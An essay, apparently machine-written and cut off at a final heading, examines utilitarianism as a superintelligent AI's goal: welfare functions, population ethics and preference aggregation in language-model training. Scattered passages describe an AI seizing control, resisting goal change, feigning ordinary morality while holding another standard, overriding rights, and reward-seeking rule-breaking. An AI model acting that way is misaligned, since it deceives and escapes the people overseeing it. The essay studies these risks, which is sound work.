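# Universalist utilitarianism as the goal of a superintelligent AI, and the objections from attachment and individual rights

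## What universalist utilitarianism is, and why it is proposed as an AI's goal

Universalist utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare, counting every sentient being's welfare equally. A being's welfare is how well its life goes for that being, and a being is sentient if it can feel pleasure or pain. British philosophers developed the view in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries as a standard for private conduct and legislation. Since the early 2000s it has also been proposed as the goal that designers should give to a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best human thinking in practically every field. Stanford's lecture page *Alignment* puts it first among three candidate goals, the other two being to make the worst-off as well off as possible and to bring about the world that the most people most want.

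Critics argue that an AI with this goal would not value love, loyalty and friendship for their own sake, and that it would override a person's rights whenever doing so increased total well-being. Some add that it might replace humanity with minds that need fewer resources to be happy. Few of these critics reject every part of utilitarianism, so it helps to separate the view's claims first.

### Five claims

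1. Only outcomes decide which acts are right (consequentialism).
2. Only welfare makes an outcome good or bad (welfarism).
3. A given amount of welfare matters equally, whoever has it (impartiality).
4. The value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare in it (aggregation, in its simplest form).
5. The right act is the one with the largest sum, and every other act is wrong (maximising).

The first four come from *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook by the philosopher Richard Chappell and other defenders of the view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *History of Utilitarianism* lists the fifth as a feature of the classical version.

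Consequentialism holds that no act is wrong in itself. A utilitarian opposes breaking promises because it usually has bad results, but has no objection when breaking one would save a life and do no comparable harm. Deontology, a family of moral views, holds instead that some acts are wrong even when they produce the best outcome.

Welfarism narrows what can make an outcome good. Suppose a cruel man suffers for his crimes. Some people think his suffering good precisely because it is bad for him, whereas a welfarist has to enter it as a loss and can defend the punishment only by what it does for others. Equality, wilderness and works of art likewise count only so far as they make somebody's life go better. (Utilitarians disagree about what a good life consists in: pleasure, getting what one wants, or a longer list of goods.)

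Utilitarianism combines two separate ideas, impartiality and summing. Impartiality means giving every person's wellbeing the same weight, whatever their relationship to the person choosing. William Godwin, an early utilitarian, imagined a fire in which a bystander can save either Archbishop Fénelon, a famous thinker, or a chambermaid. Godwin said the bystander must save Fénelon, because of his contributions to humanity, even if the chambermaid is the bystander's mother. Someone could accept impartiality but reject adding up harms across people, and so hold that no number of mild headaches is worse than a death. Utilitarians hold that some number is, though it may be enormous.

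Utilitarians disagree about the maximising claim. In the textbook's example, Sophie can save nobody, save 999 people at great personal sacrifice, or save 1,000 at an even greater one. On the maximising version, saving nobody and saving 999 are both wrong, which seems a poor way to describe the difference between them. Many utilitarians now prefer a scalar version, on which acts are better or worse by degree and no sharp line separates right from wrong.

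For an AI this quarrel matters less than it does for people, because it is mostly about blame and about how much we may demand of one another. A maximiser, an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected value of its goal, goes for the 1,000 whether or not anyone would have blamed it for stopping at 999. (Expected value multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products. A 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is worth 100 lives, so it beats a 50% chance of saving 150, which is worth 75.)

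### Why "universalist"

The word "universalist" goes back to the Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who suggested "Universalistic Hedonism" in *Methods of Ethics* (1874) as a clearer, if cumbersome, name for utilitarianism. Hedonism here is the view that happiness, understood as pleasure minus pain, is the only thing good in itself. Sidgwick wanted to distinguish the doctrine that each of us ought to seek the happiness of all from the egoist's doctrine that each ought to seek his own. He thought the two so obviously different that he wondered how anyone had confused them. He attributed the confusion partly to the psychological theory that everyone in fact pursues his own pleasure. As he pointed out, nothing follows from that theory about whether we have a duty to make other people happy.

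Jeremy Bentham, who gave utilitarianism its first systematic treatment in 1789, thought the question "Can they suffer?" determines who counts among the "all". In a passage on animals, reprinted as *A Utilitarian View*, he argued that the number of a creature's legs cannot justify leaving it to its fate. Nor can its lack of reason or speech, he argued, since a full-grown horse or dog is more rational and easier to communicate with than a newborn infant.

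Sidgwick agreed that leaving out any pleasure of any sentient being would be arbitrary. He included people not yet born, because when someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness. He concluded that if we can influence how many beings there will be, utilitarians should aim for the highest product of population and average happiness, even if the average falls. He noted that the utilitarian formula does not specify how to distribute a given total, so he added a principle of equality, but only for choosing between outcomes with the same total.

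Bentham's question also applies to a creature whatever it is made of. If some digital minds can suffer or feel pleasure, their welfare counts in the sum on the same terms as ours.

The slogan "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" is a bad guide to universalist utilitarianism, and Bentham himself came to distrust it. On one reading, it would justify enslaving 1% of a population if this greatly benefited the other 99%. A utilitarian sum does include the misery of the enslaved, but a large enough benefit to everyone else would outweigh it.

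### Three people, three outcomes

An invented case shows where the objections apply. An agent, human or machine, has one course of a drug and has promised it to Ana, a friend. Chloe, a stranger, is sicker and would gain more from it. Ben, another stranger, is healthy. A transplant of his bone marrow would make the drug work far better in Chloe, but he refuses to donate. The figures are levels of welfare and include every later effect, such as Ana's hurt feelings and any loss of trust.

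| What the agent does | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the promise and treats Ana | 8 | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| Breaks the promise and treats Chloe | 5 | 5 | 7 | 17 |
| Breaks the promise, takes Ben's marrow by force and treats Chloe | 5 | 3 | 11 | 19 |

The utilitarian choice is the bottom row. Someone who objects from attachment will do so as soon as the agent leaves the top row. Ana then loses 3 and Chloe gains 5, but Ana is the agent's friend, and the table leaves that out. Someone who objects from rights may accept giving Chloe the drug but will object to seizing Ben's marrow, where Ben loses 2 and Chloe gains 4. They can accept the arithmetic and still hold that Ben's body is not available for this purpose, whatever the gain. The promise belongs partly to both objections, since a stranger who had relied on the agent's word would also have a grievance.

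Ben's welfare does count for the utilitarian. If losing the marrow lowered his welfare by 5 points instead of 2, the bottom total would drop to 16 and the agent would leave him alone. If the transplant had only an even chance of helping Chloe, the expected total would be 17, the same as treating her without it. So Ben has some protection, but it depends on how much he would lose and how likely the transplant is to help Chloe, and his refusal adds nothing to it.

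Grau (2009), in *There is no 'I' in 'Robot'*, discusses both complaints through the film *I, Robot*, in which a central computer seizes control and harms some people to save humanity from itself. Grau thinks the rights complaint is partly right. He finds the attachment complaint powerful against utilitarianism for humans, who would have to set aside the commitments that make up a self. He finds it much weaker against utilitarianism for robots, because a designer can build a robot without such commitments. This reply addresses the agent's side of the friendship, but not Ana's.

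### From moral theory to value target

Bentham wrote for legislators as much as for private individuals, and argued from utility for prison reform, votes for women and the abolition of slavery. Almost a century later, Sidgwick made the theory more exact. People began applying it to superintelligence early this century. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) traces one strand to Hibbard, who proposed in 2002 that programmers should make a future superintelligence maximise human happiness, a narrower aim than Bentham's because it leaves out animals. Over the same decade, writers in machine ethics debated whether utilitarianism was the right theory to program into machines. Grau explains that utilitarianism is attractive because it unifies moral judgement in one simple framework and turns right and wrong into a calculation, which suits programmers and engineers. By September 2026 the argument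 had moved on to the people who build AI, and AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) alleged that utilitarians at AI companies endanger humanity.

A value target, also called an alignment target, is the final goal or standard that designers try to give an AI. The forum post *Potential alignment targets for a sovereign superintelligent AI* assumes that engineers have already solved the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals we mean it to have. Engineers have not solved it, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points to AIs that already break rules knowingly in pursuit of reward. The assumption is still useful, because the dispute about utilitarianism would remain even if engineers could give an AI any goal they liked.

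Utilitarianism has moved many people to do good, but it is more worrying as the goal of a superintelligence, partly because people have so little power. In 1861, John Stuart Mill responded to the charge that utilitarianism would take over one's whole life. He said that hardly one person in a thousand ever has the chance to be a public benefactor on a large scale, and that the rest can mostly look after themselves and those near them. This reply doesn't apply to a superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that the first one might well have no rival, and could then bring about almost any outcome and defeat any attempt to stop it. Muehlhauser and Helm conclude in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* that if such an AI's goals differed from ours, the result could be disastrous.

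We also couldn't count on the AI to change its goal later. An agent with a clear top goal judges every option by that goal, including the option of replacing it. Replacing goal X with goal Y would make X less likely to be achieved, so the agent would keep X. Bostrom presents this as reassuring, since an AI that starts out friendly would stay friendly. But a slightly wrong goal would persist for the same reason, and Bostrom warns of a "false utopia", a world that looks desirable to us now but has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing.

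A more powerful agent also has more options. Sidgwick's goal of maximizing the product of population and average happiness makes little practical difference to a person who can barely affect either number. Bostrom notes that once an artificial mind exists, another copy costs almost nothing beyond the hardware. An AI that can make minds in bulk could therefore act on Sidgwick's formula by greatly increasing the population.

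Greater intelligence would not by itself correct a bad goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends the "orthogonality thesis", that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is, because intelligence in Bostrom's sense is skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Even if there are moral truths that would move anyone who fully grasped them, an agent could be superb at planning and lack what it needs to grasp them.

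In 2003, Bostrom proposed a "philanthropic" goal, under which at least all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, would get a significant share of the benefits. He thought that if the benefits were vast enough, even a tiny share would secure a very long and very good life. This goal is close to utilitarianism in spirit, but it guarantees each person something, which maximizing total welfare does not.

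### A standard of rightness or a way of deciding

Most utilitarians would object that nobody should go through life consulting a table like the one above. They separate a standard of rightness, which says what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is how someone actually chooses. Sidgwick insisted that we need not consciously aim at the end that sets the standard. If people produce more happiness by acting from affection or habit, utilitarianism implies that they should do so. In a comparison the textbook borrows from the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, the laws of physics govern a golf ball, but the golfer does not work them out before a shot. Constant calculation as a way to live has no known defender, according to the textbook.

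It is less clear how much of this applies to an AI. People need rules such as "keep your promises" largely because they have little time and predict badly, and those reasons weaken as ability grows. A superintelligence whose goal was total welfare might keep promises as a rule, but it would have no reason to keep one if it could reliably calculate that breaking it would produce more welfare, even after counting the effects on trust. The distinction could also justify concealment. Sidgwick was prepared to accept that perhaps only an "enlightened few" should know that utilitarianism is true, if the public would be happier believing something else. An AI with the same standard would have the same reason to profess ordinary morality without holding it, so we could infer little from its good behaviour in ordinary cases about how it would act in exceptional ones.

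Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, goes further and argues that the standard of right action and the procedure for choosing actions are the same in a machine that learns by reinforcement, meaning by trying actions and receiving a reward signal. Such a machine chooses actions by estimating which will bring the most reward in the long run. Roff concludes that it is in effect a utilitarian of the crudest kind, which tests each act by whether it produces the greatest pleasure. The likeness is real but mostly formal. The reward is the machine's own score, so in Sidgwick's terms the machine looks more like an egoist, unless its designers make the score track everybody's welfare. A trained system may also act on something like habit, without estimating anything when it chooses.

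Roff's argument does apply to a designer who makes the machine calculate and maximise total welfare. Such a machine lacks the buffer that habits and rules of thumb give humans, unless the designer adds one. If the machine may never break the added rules for a higher total, its goal is no longer purely utilitarian.

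## What a universal welfare function has to specify

A designer who wanted a machine to maximise total welfare would first have to write down a welfare function, a rule that turns everybody's welfare levels into one number. The simplest candidate is a weighted sum:

W(h) = a₁u₁(h) + a₂u₂(h) + … + aₙuₙ(h)

Here h is a complete history of the world, u₁(h) is how well the first individual's life goes in that history, and a₁ is the weight on that individual's welfare. A universalist utilitarian sets every weight to 1, but the designer still has to decide what u measures, which beings get a term, and what makes a unit of Ana's welfare equal to a unit of Ben's. The designer also needs rules for comparing populations of different sizes and for choosing when nobody knows which history will follow.

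*Which consequentialism?* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009) calls these unspecified details "free variables" and treats them as a serious problem for anyone who wants to build a utilitarian machine. According to a summary on the forum LessWrong, members of every utilitarian school disagree among themselves about these details. Hedonists disagree about how much each state between agony and bliss is worth. Preference utilitarians, who take welfare to be the satisfaction of preferences, disagree about what a preference is, and whether it must actually be fulfilled or the person only has to feel satisfied.

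Utilitarians of different schools tend to recommend similar actions, which might suggest that the unspecified details matter little, but Shulman and colleagues doubt that machines would converge in the same way. Research in moral psychology suggests that people reach moral decisions largely by unconscious intuition and find the principles afterwards, so human utilitarians may agree because they share intuitions. A machine that had only the explicit principle would have no intuitions to guide it where its designers forgot to specify something.

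### What welfare is

Hedonists say that welfare is pleasure minus pain. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick tested this with an imagined "experience machine", which could give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life. Once connected, you would believe that you were writing a great novel or making friends, while your body floated in a tank. Nozick expected most of us to refuse, and concluded that we care about actually doing things and being in touch with reality, as well as about how our lives feel from the inside. A hedonist can reply that the refusal may only show reluctance to give up a familiar life. Someone who learned that their present life was the simulated one might be reluctant to leave it too.

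The example matters more for a superintelligence than for a person, because a superintelligence might be able to build the machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a cruder version among the standard objections to utilitarianism, which is that it would require us to lobotomise people if they would then get more pleasure from simple bodily enjoyments. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) collects similar cases, including Bostrom's example of an AI that is told to "make us happy" and puts electrodes in our brains' pleasure centres.

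If welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, the AI has no reason to connect people who would rather not be connected. But people want things that seem to have little to do with their own lives. I may want a stranger I met on a train to recover from an illness, but it is odd to say that my life goes better if she recovers and I never hear of it. An AI could also raise the score by changing people's preferences to match what they already have, unless the designer specifies which preferences count and when.

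A third theory says that welfare consists of a list of goods, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, which improve a life whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. Aliman and Kester favour something close to this. They suggest replacing happiness with a measure from psychology that has five parts: positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. Electrodes would score badly on most of these. The designer then has to choose the items and their exchange rates, and Muehlhauser and Helm warn that it is difficult to specify what we want. A good list doesn't rescue a badly formed goal either. As Aliman and Kester point out, an AI could satisfy "make all people flourish" by killing everyone, since nobody would then be failing to flourish. (A sum avoids this particular trap, because an empty world scores zero.)

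### Who gets a term in the sum

Caspar Oesterheld doubts that Bentham's question, "Can they suffer?", has a yes-or-no answer. In an essay on the site Reducing Suffering, he argues that any threshold for moral standing would treat two nearly identical creatures very differently if they fell on opposite sides of it. He prefers a continuous scale. The formula can include such a scale in u or in the weight a, but only the first is impartial. With the scale in u, a mouse may add less to the sum because it has less welfare at stake. If the designer instead gives the mouse a smaller a, the same amount of pain counts for less in a mouse than in a human.

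A universal welfare function also has to specify how to count digital minds. Suppose two computers each run a happy mind, using the same program and the same inputs. If each run gets its own term in the function, a billion identical runs are a billion times as good as one. If identical runs share a term, the designer has to say how different two minds must be to count separately, and a trivial difference might then double the value of a world.

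In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Oesterheld (2015) tried to define both welfare and the set of beings who have it, without assuming that the world comes divided into agents. He modeled the world as a cellular automaton, which consists of cells, each in one of a few possible states, and a fixed rule that computes the next state of the whole from the present one.

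He takes any finite patch of cells at a given time and asks which goal its pattern seems to serve. If u is a possible goal and s is the pattern, Bayes' theorem gives

P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s)

P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would have put the pattern s there. It is high if s promotes u better than most other patterns would. P(u) is how plausible the goal u is before looking at the pattern, and Oesterheld suggests giving simpler goals a higher P(u). The welfare of the pattern in a history h is the average of u(h) over all possible goals, weighted by P(u | s). To get W, he adds up the welfare of every pattern at every time step. W includes a term for a stone too, but the stone's most likely goal is one that gives every history the same value, so the stone makes no difference to any choice.

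Oesterheld's formula is probably as close as anyone has come to writing down the whole goal. He acknowledges that it is incomputable even for toy worlds, and that the infinite sum may have no definite value. He also warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the result. The formula also seems to double count, because every patch gets a term, so a brain counts once by itself and again together with each neighbouring cell.

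### Putting everyone on one scale

Oesterheld explicitly sets aside the problem of how to scale different individuals' utility functions before adding them. The functions u and 2u describe the same preferences, but 2u counts twice as much in a sum. Economists often derive utility numbers from a person's choices among gambles, but those choices do not fix the unit or the zero point.

In the case of Ana, Ben and Chloe, the agent's choice depends on the unit used to measure each person's welfare. The totals were 15 for keeping the promise to Ana, 17 for giving Chloe the drug, and 19 for also taking Ben's marrow. If we triple all of Ana's numbers, her preferences stay the same, but the totals become 31, 27 and 29, so the agent now keeps its promise.

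One repair is to give everybody a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. This makes the sum well defined, but it assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. A person choosing between two flavours of ice cream would then count for as much as a person choosing between agony and health. A hedonist can argue that some pains are twice as intense as others, whatever anyone chooses. That may be true, but the AI would still need a way to measure intensity across people, bats and computer programs.

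### Total, average or priority

Suppose the designer solves all of these problems. The AI can choose which of three populations will exist, and it knows everyone's welfare on a common scale. The last column shows the sum of the square roots of the welfare levels. This is one way to give priority to the worse off, because a gain from 4 to 9 then counts as much as a gain from 81 to 100.

| Population | Total | Average | Sum of square roots |
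|---|---|---|---|
| A: 4 people at 81 | 324 | 81 | 36 |
| B: 5 people at 100 and 5 at 4 | 520 | 52 | 60 |
| C: 10 people at 49 | 490 | 49 | 70 |

B has the highest total, A the highest average and C the highest priority-weighted sum. All three rules are impartial, because swapping the people's names would not change the results. A commitment to equal consideration therefore does not determine which one to use.

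Maximising the average has odd consequences once the AI can create people. Adding ten people at 50, a good life, to population A lowers the average to about 59. Adding one person at −10, a life of suffering, lowers it only to about 63, so an AI maximising the average would prefer to create the sufferer. It could also raise the average by killing everyone below it. Aliman and Kester give an example in which an AI carries out a secret genocide until the few people left all flourish.

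Giving priority to the worse off does not protect against overpopulation. A fourth population of 100 people at level 1 has the lowest total welfare in the comparison, at 100, but the highest sum of square roots, also 100.

Ranking populations by total welfare leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the "repugnant conclusion". For any population of very happy people, there is a much larger one that has a higher total, even though the lives in it are barely worth living. Aliman and Kester compare about 10 billion people with very high welfare to 10,000 billion with welfare just above zero. If each person in the smaller population has a welfare of 90, the larger population has the higher total as soon as each of its members has more than 0.09.

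### Arrhenius's impossibility theorem

It is natural to look for a cleverer formula. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no formula can avoid every conclusion of this sort. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, states one version informally. Any complete ranking of populations leads to at least one of these results:

- The repugnant conclusion.
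- It can be better to add a few horribly tortured people than a large number of people with lives worth living.
- An equal population can be worse than another of the same size that is less equal and has both a lower total and a lower average.
- One population can be better than another of the same size even though every person in it is less happy than their counterpart.
- It can be bad to add a group of people, but better to add a larger group who are worse off.
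- No number of excellent new lives can make up for one person's fall from slightly above zero to slightly below it.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes another version with five conditions. Eckersley also gives a simpler theorem. In its proof, ten people live at welfare level 90, and we judge their world to be at least as good as any world, however large, in which everyone is at a very low level such as 3. The first change raises the ten to 91 and adds 1,000 people at level 1. The original ten are better off and the new lives are worth living, so the world is no worse. The second change brings everyone to level 2. The ten lose 89 each and the thousand gain 1 each, and if we care about equality, this is no worse either, provided the added group is large enough. The third change raises everyone to level 3, which is plainly better. The final world is therefore better than the first, which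 contradicts our initial judgment.

Each step is plausible, but together they form a circle. The levelling step assumes that many small gains can outweigh a few large losses, which some critics of utilitarianism deny. The theorem is not a special problem for utilitarians. Aliman and Kester note that it affects non-consequentialist theories too, and total utilitarianism accepts the first result on the list but avoids the other five. Some philosophers think accepting that result is the right choice.

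Aliman and Kester offer another response to the theorem, arguing that it does not apply if a ranking depends on the mental states of the people who make it. We recoil from the huge, barely happy population, but its members might recoil from becoming a population like ours, because most of them would first have to die out or be killed. This is a fair point about changing one existing population into another. It leaves a large gap in a value target, though, because the target has to specify whose reactions count, and people who do not exist yet have none.

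### Eckersley's case against a single utility function

Eckersley concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have a utility function in the strict sense, one that ranks every pair of outcomes. Training the system on human judgments instead of writing the function by hand would not help, because the theorem also applies to a learned ranking if it is complete. Nor would combining total and average welfare, since a weighting that looks sensible for today's population would stop working if technology allowed a vastly larger one, where the total would swamp the average. Eckersley grants that one could accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, but thinks it would be irresponsible to build one into an AI system while people disagree so much about which to accept.

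He proposes to make the AI uncertain. It could leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, and he proves that at least two comparisons in any such circle must then stay open. Or it could assign probabilities to the comparisons. In a circle of four, at least one comparison must then have at least a 25% chance of being wrong, because otherwise there would be some chance that all four were right, which is impossible.

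An uncertain AI still has to act. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random or look for a clearly better option, but he admits that these suggestions are not ideal. If the AI handled its uncertainty by averaging over several candidate welfare functions and maximising the result, it would be back to one function and one complete ranking. Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended goals will almost always try to disempower others, and that uncertain agents will not do so unless those others threaten a wide range of goals. The conjecture is plausible, but he offers no proof, and an AI that was unsure about population ethics might still be sure that it needed more resources.

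I would take the theorem as a strong reason to distrust anyone who offers a welfare function without unpleasant implications.

### Risk

The usual rule is to maximise expected total welfare, which can mean accepting a high risk of extinction. Suppose total welfare is 100, and an AI is offered a gamble that is equally likely to multiply it by 2.1 or end all life. The expected total is 105, so the AI accepts. If it gets the same offer ten times, it accepts every time. The expected total is then about 163, but the chance that anyone is still alive is less than one in a thousand. A designer can make the AI more cautious, but then has to specify how cautious it should be.

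A welfare function that gives priority to the worse off also has to specify the order of the calculation. Suppose it gives this priority by adding up the square roots of people's welfare. A coin toss would give one of two people 100 and the other 0, while the alternative gives each 49. If we take square roots of what people actually end up with, the coin toss scores 10 and the safe option 14. If we first work out what each person can expect from the coin toss, which is 50, and then take square roots, the coin toss scores slightly over 14 and ranks higher. With a plain sum, the coin toss scores 100 and the safe option 98 in either order.

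### Welfare functions in language-model training

Developers already face small versions of these choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices by giving each response a score, then train the language model to write responses that score highly. When people disagree, this procedure has to combine their preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under idealised conditions, it ranks responses by how often people prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative, which is an old voting rule called the Borda count.

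Many researchers would rather maximise the sum or average of users' utilities. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) justifies the sum by a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. But comparisons between answers do not record how strongly people prefer one to the other. Suppose 60 users prefer one answer by 1 unit each, and 40 prefer another by 5 units each. The first answer wins the vote 60 to 40, but the second has the larger total gain, 200 units to 60. Halpern and colleagues show that the usual data cannot reliably identify the answer with the highest welfare, even when there are only two answers. Asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can be enough to recover the spread of preferences, if those preferences have a fairly simple structure.

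When each person gives only one comparison, the best one can do is limit the loss in average utility. Researchers measure this loss by "distortion", the worst-case ratio between the highest average utility available and the average that the trained model delivers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a method that asymptotically matches the best possible bound on distortion for every group in a chosen collection at once. Earlier work had done so only for the population as a whole.

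Maximising total welfare can leave some people worse off, even if welfare is measured perfectly. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, estimated the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language-model responses, and calculated how each would fare under different rules. Some did worse when the rule maximised total welfare than if the model had picked between responses at random, and the same was true under standard training. Guaranteeing each person a minimum level of welfare prevented this, but higher minimums reduced average welfare more. Most of the reduction was due to a small number of people with unusual preferences. These results depend on a simplified model in which 15 features of a response determine how much each person likes it.

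A welfare function can also multiply people's utilities instead of adding them. Economists call the product Nash welfare. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response gives everybody a utility of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The sums are equal, but for two people the products are 4 and 3, so multiplying favours the even split. *TriAlign* (2026) uses such a product across social groups, because training on the average may favour the majority.

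The product also removes part of the problem of comparing people. In the case of Ana, Ben and Chloe, the products are 80 for keeping the promise, 175 for giving Chloe the drug and 165 for taking Ben's marrow as well. Tripling Ana's numbers triples all three products, so their order stays the same. The agent breaks its promise and gives Chloe the drug, but does not take Ben's marrow. Ben's refusal still has no separate weight in this choice. If the transplant brought Chloe to 12 instead of 11, the product would rise to 180 and the agent would take the marrow.

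A function that multiplies people's welfare scores together depends heavily on where zero is set. As *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) points out, one person at zero makes the whole product zero, whatever happens to everyone else. Scores below zero are also a problem, because the negative scores of two people in misery would multiply to a positive number. This is a minor nuisance when the numbers are scores for chatbot answers, but a serious defect in a function that is supposed to cover all suffering.

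In *GTALIGN*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the two rules in training. They scored each response for "user welfare" (answer quality, length and reading delay) and for "model welfare", which despite its name combines answer quality, length and correct formatting. They trained one copy of a small model on the equally weighted sum of the two scores and another on the square root of their product. On mathematics problems, the product raised user welfare from 0.292 to 0.417 and lowered model welfare from 0.626 to 0.611. The pattern was the same on writing tasks, while both scores rose on ambiguous questions and safety tests.

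Zhu and colleagues report that the product gave the highest "social welfare", but they define social welfare as the product, so the comparison favours it from the start. More surprisingly, when we add the two scores in their figures, the model trained on the product also beats the model trained on the sum on all four kinds of task (1.028 against 0.918 in mathematics, for instance). The product seems to have been easier to learn from, which is useful to know for training but isn't evidence that it measures welfare better.

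## Arguments from impartiality and from superhuman ability

Three arguments for making total welfare the goal are especially strong for a superintelligence. It could be impartial where people are biased, it could foresee results that people can only guess at, and its engineers would need a goal they could state exactly. Most of the premises in these arguments support impartial concern for everyone. The few that support adding up everyone's welfare and maximising the total are the most open to doubt.

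### The point of view of the universe

The argument from impartiality comes from Sidgwick. Applied to a machine, it goes like this:

1. From a standpoint outside every particular life, one individual's good matters no more than the equal good of another.
2. A rational being ought to aim at good in general, and not only at some part of it.
3. Good in general is the sum of the goods of individuals.
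4. Only welfare is good in itself.
5. No other basic moral principle limits this aim.
6. A superintelligence would be free of the biases that stop people from acting on it.

Therefore a superintelligence should maximise total welfare.

Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, called the outside standpoint "the point of view of the Universe". He held that the equal importance of everyone's good is self-evident, as certain as the axiom that adding equals to equals gives equals. He thought some other moral principles, such as "I ought to keep my promises", might well be true but needed a justification.

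Sidgwick started from prudence. A sensible person does not prefer a small pleasure now to a larger one next year merely because it comes sooner. The good of a life is made up of the goods of its different moments, and Sidgwick held that universal good is made up of the goods of different people in the same way. He argued that a pleasure should not count for less because it is someone else's, just as it should not count for less because it comes later.

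The comparison is weakest as support for summing gains and losses across people. If I skip a holiday to pay for an operation, I get the benefit. But when the agent in the earlier example breaks its promise to Ana and gives Chloe the drug, Ana loses 3 points and gets nothing in return. Sidgwick recognized this problem. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) quotes his admission that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", and that he could not prove an egoist wrong to base his aims on it. G. E. Moore's chapter *Hedonism* reports that Sidgwick thought a person could accept the duty of benevolence as self-evident and still find it irrational to sacrifice his own happiness.

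De Lazari-Radek and Singer try to break this tie by appealing to evolution. Natural selection favoured creatures that looked after themselves, so we would find egoism compelling whether or not it was true. They think this doesn't undermine universal benevolence, because we reach it by reasoning. But selection would also make pain seem terrible to us whether or not it was bad, so the same argument may discredit the belief that pain is bad, which they want to keep. They could answer that we know how bad pain is by feeling it. Even if the argument refutes egoism, it doesn't refute utilitarianism's other rivals, such as the view that the worst off have priority or the view that promises bind everyone alike.

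The British philosopher R. M. Hare tried to derive utilitarianism from the logic of the word "ought". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* gives his example of a man who is both a debtor and a creditor, under a law that lets creditors imprison their debtors. The man can say "I will put my debtor in prison", but if he says "I ought to", he commits himself to the same treatment from his own creditor. According to Hare (1978), in *Moral Conflicts*, a moral judgement has to be acceptable to us in everybody's position, and only the judgement that does the best, all in all, for everyone meets this test.

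In a London Review of Books essay on Hare's *Moral Thinking*, Thomas Nagel replied that Hare had relied on Sidgwick's intuition while presenting it as logic. A libertarian who opposes taxes to support poor single mothers can consistently say that he would oppose them if he were one of those mothers. Nagel also pointed out that there is more than one way to combine the preferences we imagine having. Suppose the agent with the drug imagines being Ana, Ben and Chloe in turn. If it treats the three positions as equally likely and chooses the highest average, it takes Ben's marrow (6.3 against 5.7 for leaving him alone). If it gives priority to the worst position, it leaves him alone, because nobody then falls below 5, while taking the marrow puts Ben at 3. Both methods give every position equal attention. Harsanyi tried to rule out the cautious choice with axioms about risk, but impartiality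 alone does not rule it out.

Impartiality may also be required in some roles but not others. A judge must not favour her brother in court, but she may favour him in private life. A superintelligence with power over everyone would be more like a judge than like a sister, so we could reasonably demand impartiality from it even if we do not demand it from each other. But an impartial judge does not try to maximise anything. A judge who awarded a disputed house to whichever party would enjoy it more would be failing at the job. Sidgwick himself noted that impartiality in applying rules does not determine which rules to apply.

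He also acknowledged that his argument does not prove that nothing else limits the pursuit of the general good. To someone who finds several moral rules self-evident, he wrote, it shows only that benevolence is one axiom, not that it is the sole or supreme one. To go further, he argued that the other rules are vague, have exceptions and conflict, and that people then appeal to the general happiness to resolve these problems. People do often argue this way, but a principle that settles conflicts between rules need not be the source of those rules. A couple who cannot choose between two flats may let the rent decide without caring only about rent.

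Even the argument's defenders disagree about the claim that only welfare is good in itself. Sidgwick thought that on calm reflection we can justify valuing knowledge, beauty or freedom only by the happiness they bring. Hare ended up defending the satisfaction of preferences. Singer also defended it for many years, before he and de Lazari-Radek settled on desirable states of mind.

The remaining claim is that a superintelligence would be free of our biases. Natural selection did not shape it to favour its children, but training on human writing may pass on our partiality. Even an AI without our biases could care only about paperclips. Petersen nevertheless gives an ingenious reason for optimism. Even the goal "maximise paperclips" is too vague to program in advance, since it leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long that could not hold any paper. The AI would have to work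 out its goal by looking for the version that best fits everything else it believes and wants, including the goals of its future selves. For software that can copy itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant, or between an earlier self and its human designers. Petersen sees no sharp line between the designers' goals and other people's either. An AI that reasoned this way would try to reconcile everybody's goals, which Petersen thinks is roughly what ethical reasoning is.

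Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically turn out ethical at about 30%. That seems generous, because an AI could see that the differences were gradual and still care most about the goals nearest its own. Even if Petersen is right, reconciling goals is not the same as adding them, and Petersen thinks followers of Kant and of Mill could both accept the description. Sidgwick's argument, with or without Petersen's, supports only equal concern. To conclude that the AI should maximize total welfare, a designer must also assume that good is a sum of welfare and that nothing else limits its pursuit.

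### Hare's archangel

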